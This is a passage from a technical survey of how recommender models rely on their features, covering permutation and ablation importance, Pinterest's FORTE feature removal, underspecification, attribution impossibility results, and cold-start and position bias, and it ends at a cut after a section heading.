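Blanking, or ablation, takes about as much computation as shuffling, and its result depends on the blank value. When Wang and colleagues fed average embeddings into a ranker trained on Criteo, its output was 0.293. They treat 0.5 as neutral and conclude that average values bias the test. That standard is debatable because recommendation data contain more non-clicks than clicks, as they acknowledge, and an uninformed prediction should arguably be close to the overall click rate. In their experiments, the choice of blank made little difference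 when the model kept most of its fields but mattered more when it kept only a few, probably because fewer correlated fields were left to make up for a bad choice.

Some methods estimate the effect of every feature at once, without a separate run for each. They multiply the slope of the error by the distance between a feature's real value and the blank one, which assumes that the error changes in a straight line. If the error is x² + 3, replacing x = 2 with 0 reduces it from 7 to 3, a change of 4. The slope at x = 2 is 4 and the distance is 2, so the estimate is 8, twice the true change. Wang and colleagues reduce this mistake by averaging the slope over several points between the two values.

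Retraining a model without a feature shows whether the feature is dispensable. This test takes the most computation per feature, because each feature needs its own training run, so a model with 1,000 features needs 1,000 runs. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, point out that retraining compares two different models and so doesn't measure how much either of them relies on the feature. They call what it measures algorithm reliance, which is how much the training procedure needs the feature.

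Shapley values divide the joint effect among the features. When both copies start out blanked, restoring either one reduces the error by 0.75, and restoring the other reduces it by another 0.25. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each copy 0.5. The shares always add up to the joint effect, which shuffling or blanking one feature at a time doesn't guarantee. An exact calculation needs the model's accuracy for every combination of features, and 111 features have about 2.6 × 10³³ combinations. In practice, engineers sample some of the orders, which makes the estimates noisy.

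### How Pinterest removes features

Pinterest, a site where people search for and save images, runs hundreds of models with tens to thousands of features each. *FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system for finding features to remove. Useless features tend to stay in the models because a team can justify a new feature by a gain on one metric, but can remove an old one only if no metric gets worse. Every removal also needs an A/B test, and teams prefer to use their limited testing capacity on changes that might bring larger gains.

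FORTE measures the effect of disturbing a feature or group of features by

score = 100 × (metric afterwards − metric before) / metric before

The sign flips for metrics where lower is better. If shuffling a feature reduces AUC from 0.80 to 0.79, its score is −1.25. A negative score therefore means the model relies on the feature, and a positive score means the model did better without the feature's signal. Most other work on permutation importance reports reliance as a positive number.

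Testing each feature separately used to be too slow to do daily. The new software keeps two versions of each batch of data in memory, an intact one and an altered one with every feature shuffled or blanked. Each experiment takes the features being tested from the altered version and the rest from the intact one. On 3 million examples, an additional experiment takes 41 seconds, compared with 45 minutes for a separate run.

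The system shuffles each feature only once and uses the saved computation to process more examples. In Pinterest's tests, one shuffle of 150,000 examples matched the feature ranking from a larger run better than ten shuffles of 15,000 did, though both processed the same number of rows. This supports using a single shuffle to rank features, but it doesn't show that any individual score is accurate.

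By default, a feature becomes a candidate for removal if the model's reliance on it is low, stays near the bottom of the feature ranking and isn't rising. These conditions must hold for every prediction the model makes. Engineers then disturb the candidates together, retrain the model without them and run an A/B test before people review the launch. Once no model uses a feature, the company can also stop collecting it.

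Arun and colleagues describe two feature removals. The first was from a search model that predicts, on a five-point scale, how relevant a Pin is to a query. The model had 111 features, and FORTE identified nested sets of 32, 48 and 59 as candidates for removal. Blanking the candidates together changed accuracy by 0.1%. Retraining without each set in turn changed it by at most 0.0011, which the team counts as neutral. The offline tests showed no meaningful difference between removing 32 features and removing 59.

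In the A/B test, none of the three retrained models significantly worsened search relevance, in the US or elsewhere, but removing 59 features worsened a secondary guardrail, a metric that Pinterest monitors to catch unwanted side effects. The company rejected that set and removed the set of 48 instead, which was 43.2% of the model's features. The paper doesn't name the guardrail or give the size of the change. The offline tests couldn't have predicted this result. The extra eleven features may have supported something that those tests didn't measure, or the result may have been a chance finding among several metrics.

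The other case was the Pin Ranker, which ranks Pins for roughly half of Pinterest's traffic. FORTE found eight features whose shuffling didn't reduce PR-AUC for any of the model's predictions. PR-AUC resembles AUC but gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking when the predicted action is rare. Retraining without the eight features changed the model's accuracy at comparing pairs of Pins by 0.0001. A three-week A/B test found no statistically significant fall in clickthroughs, repins or closeups (when a user opens a Pin for a better look). After launch, the model had 29.9% fewer trainable parameters, and its serving throughput was 19.8–25.5% higher.

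The number of features removed is a poor guide to how much a model shrinks. Removing 48 features from the search model cut its trainable parameters by only 2.3%, because most of the parameters were in a large language component that compares queries with Pins. In the Pin Ranker, eight features accounted for a much larger share of the parameters.

Arun and colleagues conclude from the non-negative scores that the eight features gave the Pin Ranker "no predictive signal the model used". The scores alone don't establish that the model ignored these features. A positive score means that shuffling the feature changed some predictions and improved the metric, so the feature had been making the ranking worse. Pinterest needed to know whether it could do without the features, and the retraining and A/B tests provide better evidence on that question, though they can't exclude a small loss or a loss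 to a small group. The search model serves more than 45 languages, but the A/B analysis split the traffic only into US and non-US, and the researchers acknowledge that this could hide harm within either group.

### Individual scores and joint effects

The Pinterest team also tested whether single-feature scores predict the effect of shuffling many features at once. Using 1.5 million examples, they shuffled 189 feature groups in the Pin Ranker, all with non-negative scores for predicting closeups. The individual scores added up to a 6.554% gain in AUC, but shuffling all 189 groups together gave a gain of 3.084%. The gain peaked at 3.899% with 64 groups shuffled, and shuffling the rest reduced it.

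These figures come from a frozen model, which ranked closeups better without the signals. A retrained model might not gain as much, because training would already have adjusted the other weights.

A duplicated feature can produce this kind of gap. Suppose two copies of a useless feature each add an error of 1 to a prediction, so the total error is 2 and the squared error is 4. Blanking either copy alone lowers the squared error to 1, a gain of 3, so the two individual scores sum to 6. But blanking both lowers it to 0, a gain of only 4. Selection may also have inflated Pinterest's sum. If the team chose the groups using the same measurements it added up, it kept scores that chance had pushed above zero and dropped those that chance had pushed below.

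For anyone removing features, the more worrying error is to miss one that the ranker relies on. When the researchers shuffled the groups one after another, 176 of the steps changed AUC, and 68 of those lowered it. All 68 groups had passed the individual test. Suppose, for example, that a ranker promotes a video if either of two identical flags is set. Setting one flag to zero everywhere changes nothing, so each passes the individual test, but an engineer who removed both on that basis would destroy the signal and harm the model.

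Each group's measured effect depends on the order in which the groups are shuffled, so the researchers averaged it over 20 random orders, a form of Shapley sampling. The total effect was stable at 3.079%, with a standard error of 0.008%, but each group's share was much less stable. Of the 176 groups with a positive individual score, only 53 had a positive effect in every order. The researchers concluded that such estimates can be used to rank features for further testing but aren't stable enough for deciding which ones to remove.

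Reliance also changed with the prediction and the metric:

| Prediction and metric | Sum of individual scores | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Closeups, AUC | +6.554% | +3.079% |
| Closeups, PR-AUC | +4.909% | +2.348% |
| Clickthroughs, AUC | −10.698% | +1.996% |
| Clickthroughs, PR-AUC | not given | −3.769% |

An engineer who added up the individual scores for clickthrough AUC would conclude that the model relied heavily on these features, but shuffling them all together raised that AUC. It lowered PR-AUC for the same prediction. One group, which describes the type of content, had an average effect of −0.042% on closeup AUC and +8.385% on clickthrough AUC. The clickthrough figure is larger than the joint effect of all 189 groups, so the other 188 must have contributed about −6.4% in total.

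A claim about the designers' model, such as "the ranker uses content type", is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prediction, the metric, and which other features stay intact. Pinterest's practice of requiring a low score for every prediction is a sensible precaution, but it misses features that matter only together, unless engineers happen to put them in the same group.

### Whether importance rankings agree and last

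Meta has used importance scores to decide which embedding tables to shrink. In *Intelligent Embedding Pruning for Large-Scale Recommendation Models* (2026), Khazane, Saad-Falco and colleagues studied three Meta models with 423, 555 and 1,012 categorical features. They removed more rows from tables whose features had low scores, whereas the usual rule removes the most rows from the largest tables. Computing the scores added 4–11% to training time.

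Using the scores to choose what to shrink saved more memory than the usual rule on all three models and left the error lower. In the model with 1,012 features, memory use fell by about 32%, compared with 28% under the usual rule, and error fell by 0.059%, compared with 0.039%. In the model with 555 features, error rose by about 1.4%, compared with 2.2% under the usual rule. Meta treats a relative change of 0.02% as significant, so shrinking still made that model significantly worse, even when the scores guided it. In the smallest model, the difference in error between the two rules was only 0.008 percentage points, which is below that threshold.

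Khazane and colleagues compared shuffling with Shapley sampling on only one model. Shuffling led to better results and varied less between training runs. They suspect Shapley sampling needed far more data to give good scores at this scale, so the result is weak evidence about Shapley values themselves.

They did use Shapley sampling to measure how long an importance ranking lasts. Among the 100 highest-scoring features, the rank correlation between measurements a month apart was 0.85–0.92, depending on the model, and 9–12% of the features changed. After two months the correlation was 0.67–0.81, and 21–34% of the features changed. The largest model's ranking changed most. Some of this change may be sampling noise. The figures also cover only the top of the ranking, so an engineer who wants to delete a feature that looks useless today can't tell from them whether it will still look useless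 in a month.

Different methods can also disagree about the same data. *ERASE* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven ways of selecting features for recommenders. On four public data sets, the rankings from shuffling differed most from those of AutoField, which learns a gate for each field. AutoField was better at choosing a small set of useful fields, while shuffling did well at finding a few redundant fields to drop. This makes sense because shuffling tests each feature with all the others present, so it can give a low score to a feature that would be valuable if its near-copies were removed.

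Jia and colleagues also used an industrial data set with about 700 million examples and 157 features. The company had already tested each feature by leaving it out, and had found each one more or less useful. Yet three methods, including shuffling and AutoField, could remove about 80 features without reducing accuracy. The earlier tests may have measured gains too small to distinguish from noise, or engineers may have run them before adding other features that carried the same information. In a week-long A/B test on about a million users of a video platform, removing 30% of the features cut latency by about 20% without changing video views or average playing time.

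Facebook already had long feature lists with few strong features a decade earlier. In *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), He, Pan and colleagues scored each feature in a set of decision trees by how much the splits on it reduced the error. The top ten features accounted for about half of the total importance, and the last 300 for less than 1%. Today's rankers are mostly neural networks, for which this score isn't available, but the same caution applies to low scores. A tree may rarely split on an informative feature because it has already split on a near-copy.

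### Equally accurate models can use different features

In the watch-time example, the two copies each had a weight of 0.5, but any two weights that add up to 1 would give the same predictions on real data. A model could even put all the weight on either copy and ignore the other. These models are equally accurate but use the copies differently, so measuring which features one model uses doesn't show which ones another would use.

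Fisher and colleagues therefore measure a range. They define model reliance as a ratio:

model reliance = error after shuffling the feature / error before

A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the error. A Rashomon set contains every model in a chosen class whose error is within a small margin of a reference model's. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on the feature among the models in that set.

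Suppose the noise in watch time has a variance of 0.5, so every model with weights that add up to 1 has an error of 0.5. Shuffling the first copy increases the error by twice the square of that copy's weight. If neither weight can be negative, the increase ranges from 0 to 2, and reliance on that copy ranges from 1 to 5. A single trained model could fall anywhere in this range.

When the top of the range is close to 1, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, so engineers can discard it with little loss of performance. When the bottom is well above 1, every good model relies on it. In the example, the range is too wide to support either conclusion, although the two copies together are essential.

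Fisher and colleagues give methods for computing the range for linear and kernel models, but describe the problem as unsolved for neural networks, which include most large rankers. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that existing measures of importance across many good models are unstable, so the results may not be reliable even where researchers can compute them.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examine the wider problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models may behave differently once conditions change. If the data feed for the first copy of past watch time breaks, a model that gives the two copies weights of 1 and 0 loses its only useful input, while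 one with weights of 0 and 1 is unaffected. The company could not have told from the original accuracy test which kind of model it had. Routine retraining could also move a ranker from one kind to the other, which may account for some of the drift that Meta measured.

In the RecSys 2024 Challenge, teams ranked Danish news articles by how likely a reader was to click on them. Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues (2025), in *Why Design Choices Matter in Recommender Systems*, report that the best models had similar accuracy but markedly different results on other metrics. According to *RecSys Challenge 2024* (2024), the organisers included these metrics to learn how each recommender would affect the flow of news, compared with selection by editors.

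This shows that equally accurate recommenders can produce different feeds, but it doesn't show that they rely differently on the same inputs, because the teams built their own features and chose their own methods. *EB-NeRD* (2024), which describes the data set, attributes a difference in scores between two teams to their data pipelines and feature engineering, since both used the same software for building decision trees. A test of underspecification would have to hold these choices fixed, retrain one ranker with different random seeds, and compare how much each version relies on each input.

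### A limit on explaining single predictions

Reliance is an average over a data set. A creator or an auditor may instead want to know about a single video, for example whether a slightly higher past click rate would raise its score for a particular viewer. Attribution methods divide a single prediction among the features. Two popular methods are SHAP, which uses Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes between a baseline and the example.

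*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such shares can be useless for this purpose. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction over a baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the share it would get if its function were the whole model.

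The problem appears even with one feature. Suppose a model uses only past click rate, which is 2 for the video and 0 for the baseline. By completeness, the attribution equals the prediction at 2 minus the prediction at 0, so it is zero if the model predicts 10% at both. One such model might predict 10% at every click rate. Another might dip to 5% between 0 and 2 and be rising at 2, and a third might peak at 15% between 0 and 2 and be falling at 2. A slightly higher click rate would leave the first model's prediction unchanged, raise the second's and lower the third's, but the attribution is zero for all three.

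The general proof is similar. For any behaviour close to the example and any attribution value, there is a model that has both, because its outputs outside that neighbourhood can be adjusted to produce the required value. The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to allow this, which neural networks of moderate size are, and a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood.

Suppose an auditor wants a rule that uses only the attribution to decide whether a model responds to small changes in a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

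specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the lowest probability, across all models that respond, that the rule detects the response. Specificity is the lowest probability, across all models that don't respond, that the rule reports no response. A rule with a sensitivity of 80% therefore has a specificity of at most 20%. An auditor could do as well by ignoring the model and reporting a response at random 80% of the time.

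The theorem describes a worst case that may not arise in networks trained on real data. To check, the researchers trained ten networks on each of several data sets, though none was a deployed recommender. They used SHAP and Integrated Gradients to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the feature at all. Both methods performed close to random guessing. Plain slopes and two other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

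The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, whose behaviour near an example is the same as their behaviour everywhere else. It also doesn't rule out using the slope of the output to predict the effect of a very small change. It doesn't directly cover reliance measured by shuffling, which concerns a model's accuracy over a whole data set. Pinterest's Shapley estimates also divide up a change in accuracy, so their instability is a separate problem.

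As a simple alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. For the ground truth in their experiments, they made 20 copies of each example, varied one feature across them by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. An engineer could use the same method to check the claim that more reports lower a video's predicted chance of a click. Testing 20 values of every feature in a ranker with 1,000 features would take 20,000 predictions for one viewer and one video, which is practical for a sample of cases but not for every item in a feed. The engineer also has to choose realistic values because this method, like shuffling, can create impossible examples, such as a video with 500 reports and only ten views.

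## When past engagement crowds out the other features

In deployed rankers, historical features such as click counts and click rates tend to outweigh the other features. A new item has no history, so its score depends on features that training may have given very little weight. Pinterest has measured this imbalance in a live ranker and tried several ways to correct it.

### Why training favours historical features

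A video's past click rate is the average, over earlier viewers, of the same label the model has to predict. If 10% of viewers click, the standard error of the measured rate falls from 6.7 percentage points after 20 viewers to 0.3 after 10,000. By then the rate already reflects how a typical viewer responds to the thumbnail, title and topic, so content features mostly help only in predicting how a particular viewer differs from the typical one.

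Most training examples also come with a full history, because an established video enters the data every time someone sees it. Suppose the video site predicts watch time with a linear model with two inputs, and engineers have rescaled all three variables to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One input is past watch time, which for established videos equals the true value (ignoring random noise). The other is a content score whose correlation with the true value is 0.5. For new videos, the software enters a past watch time of 0.

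The best weight on the content score is 0 for established videos and 0.5 for new ones, but the model has only one content weight. If 2% of training examples come from new videos, training sets that weight to about 0.013. The average squared error on new videos is then 0.987, hardly better than the 1 a model would get by always predicting the average. A content weight of 0.5 would have reduced the error to 0.75.

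In *Warmer for Less*, Ebrahimi, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in the model that ranks Related Pins, the recommendations under a Pin that a user has opened. Removing the model's historical features reduced PR-AUC much more than removing all its other features, including content features. The average gradient size was also smaller for the non-historical features throughout training, and the researchers conclude that historical signals dominate the model's updates.

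The gradients are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem, because the researchers measured how strongly the prediction responds to each input. In a logistic model, this slope is p(1 − p) × w_j, which is large when the weight w_j is already large, whereas the update to the weight depends on x_j. A large slope can therefore result from the model's reliance on a feature rather than cause it. The researchers' interpretation works better for embeddings, because the update to an embedding row is proportional to the slope. Gradient starvation may also contribute, since history removes much of the error that could train the weights on content features.

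The ranker's choices then add to the imbalance. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a system predicts too little engagement for new content, it shows that content less often and so collects even less training data about it.

### Lower scores for new Pins

Among examples where the user acted on the Pin, the Related Pins model scored new Pins 8–14% lower than established ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues treat this as bias, but a perfectly calibrated model would also show a gap.

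Suppose half of all videos have a 20% chance of a click and half have a 5% chance. The model predicts the right chance for each established video, but it can't distinguish the two groups among new videos, so it correctly predicts the average, 12.5%, for all of them. Most clicks on established videos go to the videos with a 20% chance, so the average prediction across all clicks on established videos is 17%. Across clicks on new videos it is 12.5%, which is 26% lower, although none of the predictions is biased.

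Among examples without a click, the same arithmetic gives new videos slightly higher scores than established ones. But according to the paper, Pinterest's model gives established Pins higher scores on these examples too, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. New Pins also received less engagement in the training data, which would justify somewhat lower scores. Comparing predicted with actual engagement among new Pins alone would be a better test of bias.

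### Three changes to Pinterest's ranker

The researchers' main change to the architecture gives non-historical features a shorter route to the output. In the original model, one part, I, combines all the features, and another part, F, turns the result into predictions:

z = I([x_h; x_nh]), y = F(z)

Here x_h holds the historical features, x_nh holds the others, and the brackets mean that the software joins the lists end to end. The new model passes x_nh to F a second time:

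y = F([z; x_nh])

The extra path adds 4.96% to the number of parameters. The team compared it with ALDI, an existing method that adds 28.89% by building a separate tower (a parallel sub-network) for non-historical features. In offline tests, they measured how often users saved at least one of the top three fresh Pins, which are Pins created in the last 28 days. The extra path raised this rate by 1.61%, while ALDI lowered it by 0.19%.

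The second change adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to the squared difference between the average scores of established and new items. Among Pins that users clicked to see more closely, it narrowed the gap from 13.65% to 0.53%. The penalty pulls the two averages together even if new items are less engaging, so it may favor new items more than the training data supports.

The last change, mixup, creates extra training examples by blending the internal vectors of two random examples, and their labels in the same proportions. The team then tested all three changes on live traffic, with about 12 million users in each group:

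| Change | Clicks on fresh Pins | Saves of fresh Pins |
|---|---|---|
| Extra path for non-historical features | +4.48% | +5.98% |
| Penalty on the score gap | +4.07% | +7.88% |
| Mixup | +3.19% | +2.45% |
| All three | +9.68% | +9.62% |

With all three changes, saves across all Pins fell by 0.32%, which the team counts as neutral. The figures in the table are totals, so they would rise if the ranker simply showed fresh Pins more often. Since overall engagement held roughly steady, the additional fresh Pins presumably did about as well as the Pins they replaced.

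The result for the extra path is the most informative about the original model, because the path carried only features that Part I already received. The improvement suggests that these features contained useful information about new Pins that ordinary training had left unused. Removing some of the non-historical features also reduced accuracy more in the modified model than in the original.

### Hiding the history during training

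Feature dropout is a simpler remedy. It blanks the historical features in a random share of training examples, so the model has to predict their outcomes from its other inputs.

In the linear example, blanking the history until half of all examples lack it raises the content weight from 0.013 to 0.29 and lowers the error on new videos from 0.987 to 0.80. But it also lowers the weight on past watch time to 0.86 and raises the error on established videos from almost nothing to 0.06. The model uses the same content weight for both groups, so reducing the error on one increases it on the other.

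When Ebrahimi and colleagues tried dropout in offline tests, it reduced saves among the top three results by 1.02% for fresh Pins and by 0.28% overall. They remark that it is hard to choose which historical features to drop. Gudmundsson and colleagues, also at Pinterest, had more success. They compared uniform dropout, which blanks all of an item's engagement features at once, with individual dropout, which blanks each one independently. Individual dropout consistently performed better. In an importance analysis, models trained this way relied less on engagement features and more on content and context. The paper doesn't report the size of this shift or the dropout rate.

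It is slightly surprising that individual dropout did better, because uniform dropout more closely imitates a brand-new Pin. With ten engagement features and a dropout rate of 50%, individual dropout blanks all ten in only about one example in a thousand. Many Pins have a short, unreliable history, which individual dropout may imitate better, and this could explain the result. Individual dropout also discourages the model from depending on any single count.

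The team didn't find hiding user histories effective, so they applied dropout only to item histories. This makes sense because when a Pin is new, the system still has histories for the users it shows the Pin to.

Dropout reduces reliance on engagement for all Pins, but the team wanted the model to use content for new Pins and past engagement for established ones. So they added a module that multiplies features together, and gave it the Pin's age along with its content and engagement features. In the linear example, the equivalent is a separate content weight for new videos. Training would set that weight to 0.5 and the one for established videos to 0, without making predictions worse for either group.

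Some of Pinterest's "content" features also depended on past engagement. PinSage, one of its main embeddings, is optimised for the graph that links Pins to the boards where users have saved them. A new Pin often has few such links, so its PinSage embedding puts it at a disadvantage. The team added embeddings computed only from the content, but these can take time to compute, so a new Pin may not have them yet. Using a default value for a missing embedding also penalised new Pins. The software now fills each dimension of a missing embedding with a random draw from a normal distribution fitted to other Pins' values in that dimension.

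On Related Pins, improvements to the ranker's features raised engagement with fresh Pins by 5.57%. They raised it by 18.52% for under-explored Pins, which have too little engagement data to be judged reliably. These figures are sums of the gains from several launches, so we can't tell from them how much dropout contributed.

### Display position on YouTube

People are more likely to click on a recommended video when it is near the top of the list, whatever the video is. A ranker that learns from clicks therefore has to separate the effect of the video from the effect of its position. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways of doing this on YouTube.

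A video's position in the list helps to explain past clicks, but it isn't known when the ranker scores new candidates, because those scores determine it. Past positions also reflect an earlier ranker's scores, with the highest-scoring videos at the top. If the new model uses position to explain a click, it may learn less about what made the video appealing.

The simplest method trains with position as an ordinary input and then gives every candidate the same position when the model is in use. Another method, adversarial training, adds a side task that predicts position from the main model's internal values. Reversing that task's gradient then pushes information about position out of the main model. The third method puts position in a small network of its own, the shallow tower, which also receives the type of device:

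log-odds of a click = main tower(other features) + shallow tower(position, device)

Suppose viewers click on a video 27% of the time at the top of the list and 12% at the bottom, which are log-odds of about −1 and −2. The shallow tower can account for the difference by adding 1 at the top and 0 at the bottom, so the main tower outputs −2 for the video in both positions.

In live tests, YouTube's engagement metric changed as follows:

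| Treatment of position | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary input | −0.07% |
| Adversarial training | +0.01% |
| Shallow tower | +0.24% |

YouTube's model treats position as missing when it ranks videos. During training, the software also hides position in 10% of examples to keep the model from relying on it too much.

The paper doesn't establish why the ordinary input did worse. One likely reason is that position can interact with every other feature inside a deep network, so fixing it at one value may help some videos and harm others. With separate towers, the missing value shifts all candidates' log-odds by the same amount, so their order doesn't change.

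Adding the two towers together doesn't guarantee that each learns its intended part. The main tower receives many of the features that determined a video's old position, so it can partly predict position and absorb some of the effect of position. The learned position effect declined further down the list, as expected. But the researchers chose not to randomise positions, which makes it hard to check whether the size of the effect is right.

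Pinterest now separates engagement history in a similar way. In a retrieval model for Related Pins, Gudmundsson and colleagues compute separate embeddings for content and engagement and combine them only at a late stage, so the final embedding retains more information about the content.

### Dislikes as inputs and as labels

A model can make little use of a feature it receives because the training objective doesn't reward using it. *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* (Wang, Halpern and colleagues, 2023) studied this on a Google short-form content platform with billions of users. The model in the study selects candidates for later ranking. It uses the sequence of items a user has interacted with to predict which item will next get a positive response.

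The team gave the model a flag for each past item that the user had disliked. In a second version, they also used dislikes as training labels, by adding a term to the loss:

loss = −Σ r_i log p_i − Σ w_i log(1 − p_i)

The first sum covers items with positive feedback, and the second covers disliked items. The model's probability of recommending item i is p_i, and engineers tune r_i and w_i to set how much each example counts. The second sum is large when the model gives disliked items high probabilities, and it approaches zero as those probabilities do. Giving disliked items a negative weight in the first sum would be simpler, but that loss has no lower limit as p_i approaches zero, and the researchers warn that its gradient grows without limit.

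The researchers ran live tests and also simulated 2,000 users who each responded at random to a series of items. At the 50th item, the simulation split into two branches. The user watched for a long time in both but clicked "dislike" in only one. The researchers then compared how many of the next recommendations in each branch resembled that item.

| Use of dislikes | Dislikes on the live homepage | Similar content after a dislike | Same creator after a dislike |
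|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | −0.34% (not significant) | −22.7% | −22.8% |
| Input and label | −2.44% | −60.8% | −64.1% |

The version that received dislikes only as inputs still responded to them, and its recommendations changed by more than a fifth. It learned to respond only as far as doing so helped it predict the next positive interaction. A live test of the whole system could easily miss that response, because later stages also act on dislikes.

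A cruder rule that deleted disliked items from the user's history reduced dislikes by 0.84%. It may have helped because an item left in the history can still count as a sign of interest in its topic, even if it is flagged as disliked. The researchers don't report a version that used dislikes as labels but not as inputs, so the effect of the labels alone is unknown.

Skips are far more common than dislikes, and using them as negative labels increased overall enjoyment in the platform's immersive feed by 0.40%. *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed video system that models several levels of negative feedback. The system increased average watch time by 6.2% and reduced fast skips by 9.4%. These results are for the whole system and don't separate the effect of inputs from that of labels.

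### Replacing images and text with noise

Multimodal recommenders receive images and text about each item, along with records of who bought or reviewed it. If such a model beats a simpler one, the content may have helped, or the larger network may have done better for other reasons. Pomo, Attimonelli and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Recommender Systems Really Leverage Multimodal Content?* by replacing the image embeddings with random numbers, keeping the number of inputs the same. They used four models and Amazon's baby, pets and clothing categories.

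The models VBPR, LATTICE and FREEDOM did better with real images than with noise in every category. BM3 did about as well with noise as with real images on pets and clothing, and only slightly better with real images on baby products. The researchers suggest that BM3's accuracy may come more from its architecture than from content.

But the same researchers found that BM3 could use content when it was represented differently. The image embeddings in the noise test came from ResNet50, a standard image network, and BM3 got little from them. When they replaced these with embeddings from newer vision-language models, BM3's Recall@20 on clothing (the share of a user's held-out items that appear among the top 20 recommendations) rose from 4.09% to as much as 4.70%.

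Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 14 models in *Are Multimodal Embeddings Truly Beneficial for Recommendation?* They replaced images, text or both with noise or constants during and after training. The test therefore measures whether a model can perform as well when trained without that content, not how much an already trained model relies on it. When both images and text were replaced, most models' scores on NDCG, a measure of ranking accuracy, fell by between 20% and more than 60%, but those of VBPR, BM3 and SLMRec hardly changed.

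Text accounted for most of the effect. On baby products, FREEDOM lost 29.5% when both text and images were removed and 28.0% when only the text was removed. Removing only the images made little difference to most models, and one model, PGL, did slightly better on clothing without them. But the value of each kind of content probably depends on what people are choosing. *Does Multimodality Improve Recommender Systems as Expected?* (2025), which also covers news, food, music and places, reports that the importance of each kind varies from task to task.

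VBPR benefited from images in the first noise study but not from images and text in the second. The studies used different versions of the Amazon data and different software, so it's hard to tell why their results differ.

Large losses in such tests can also overstate the value of content. FREEDOM uses content to link similar items in a graph, so noise makes it link unrelated products. Part of its loss may come from these false links, which a model without a content graph wouldn't have. On the other hand, the tests may understate the value of content because both teams removed items with fewer than five reviews (ten for clothing in the study by Pomo and colleagues). That filter excludes the newest items, for which content should matter most.

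### Models that receive only histories

Some recent rankers, such as those described by X and in *Gryphon-v2*, replace item-level statistics and most other hand-made features with a raw list of the user's past actions. Item popularity can still influence such a model through its learned weights. In a simple model that gives each item its own constant and has no other inputs, an item that 10% of viewers click on gets a constant of −2.2, the log-odds of 10%. The constant encodes the item's past click rate, but since that rate is no longer a feature, nobody can shuffle it to measure how much the model relies on it.

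Interaction records can go a long way without content. In the Amazon experiments of Pomo and colleagues, the best models that used only such records had these Recall@20 scores, compared with the best multimodal ones:

| Category | Interactions only | With content | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | 7.47% | 7.81% | 5% |
| Pets | 9.23% | 10.36% | 12% |
| Clothing | 4.00% | 4.70% | 18% |

On pets and clothing, the best method without content was Item-kNN, which recommends items whose users overlap with those of the items a person already chose. The comparison slightly favours content, because the content result is the best of many combinations of model and embedding. These are also small academic models, so the percentages may not apply to a large ranker trained on long histories.

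A model that represents items only by their identifiers does especially poorly with new items, because their embeddings are still untrained. One way to bring content back in is to use semantic IDs, which are short codes computed from an item's content. Similar items can share parts of their codes, so a new item can benefit from what the model learned about older ones. Gudmundsson and colleagues found that adding semantic IDs to their existing models helped fresh content.

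The designers still choose what a history records and which actions serve as labels. The dislike experiments by Wang and colleagues show how much those choices can matter.

### When ignoring content is the right answer

Neglecting content may be the best way for a model to meet its objective. In the linear example, with 2% new videos, the average error is about 0.020 without dropout. Dropout reduces the error on new videos but raises the average to 0.076. If the goal is average accuracy and the model can have only one content weight, that weight should be near zero.

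With a separate content weight for new videos, the average error would be 0.015, lower than in either case. The original model falls short of this because its architecture prevents it from treating the two groups differently. The error on new videos would fall by almost a quarter, but the overall average would fall by only 0.005, so an engineer who looks only at average accuracy could easily miss the improvement.

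The offline results for Pinterest's extra path look similar. The path improved results for fresh Pins by 1.3–1.6%, but made no measurable difference across all Pins (+0.07% and −0.09%). The original model was therefore leaving useful information about new Pins unused. A feature that seems worthless on average may matter for new items, which is a reason for caution about systems, such as FORTE, that look for features to remove.

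Pinterest also wants a continuing supply of good content, an aim that accuracy doesn't capture, even for new items. Showing a new Pin helps reveal whether it is good, but the benefit may come months later and go to other users. Training a model to predict the current user's next action doesn't account for that benefit.

To measure the benefit of fresh content, Gudmundsson and colleagues stopped showing one group of users anything created after the experiment began. For a comparison group, they removed an equal amount of content at random. The paper reports that the long-term retention benefits of exploring fresh content outweighed the short-term drawbacks. Between 2024 and 2025, the gain in successful sessions from fresh content grew by 24% in North America and by 49% elsewhere. These figures measure growth in the gain, not in total sessions, and they reflect the whole exploration system.

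Pinterest pursues this aim partly outside the trained model. Its software adds a bonus to the final score of Pins that few people have seen:

bonus = α / √(1 + β × impressions)

People set α, the size of the bonus, and β, which determines how quickly it fades. With β = 0.01, a Pin loses half its bonus after 300 impressions and 90% after 9,900. The team can therefore promote new Pins without changing what the model predicts about them.

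Changing the predictions can be riskier. When the team applied a strong penalty on the score gap to Pinterest's search engine, the results became significantly less relevant to users' queries, so the team had to use the penalty much more cautiously there than on Related Pins.

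## Designed parts of a network that training leaves idle or puts to another use

Engineers choose a network's parts as well as its inputs. They may add sub-networks that several predictions can share, a table of codes for describing items, or a layer that processes a user's history in order. They expect each part to do a particular job, but training only reduces prediction error, so it can leave a part idle or use it for something else.

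### How one expert can take over

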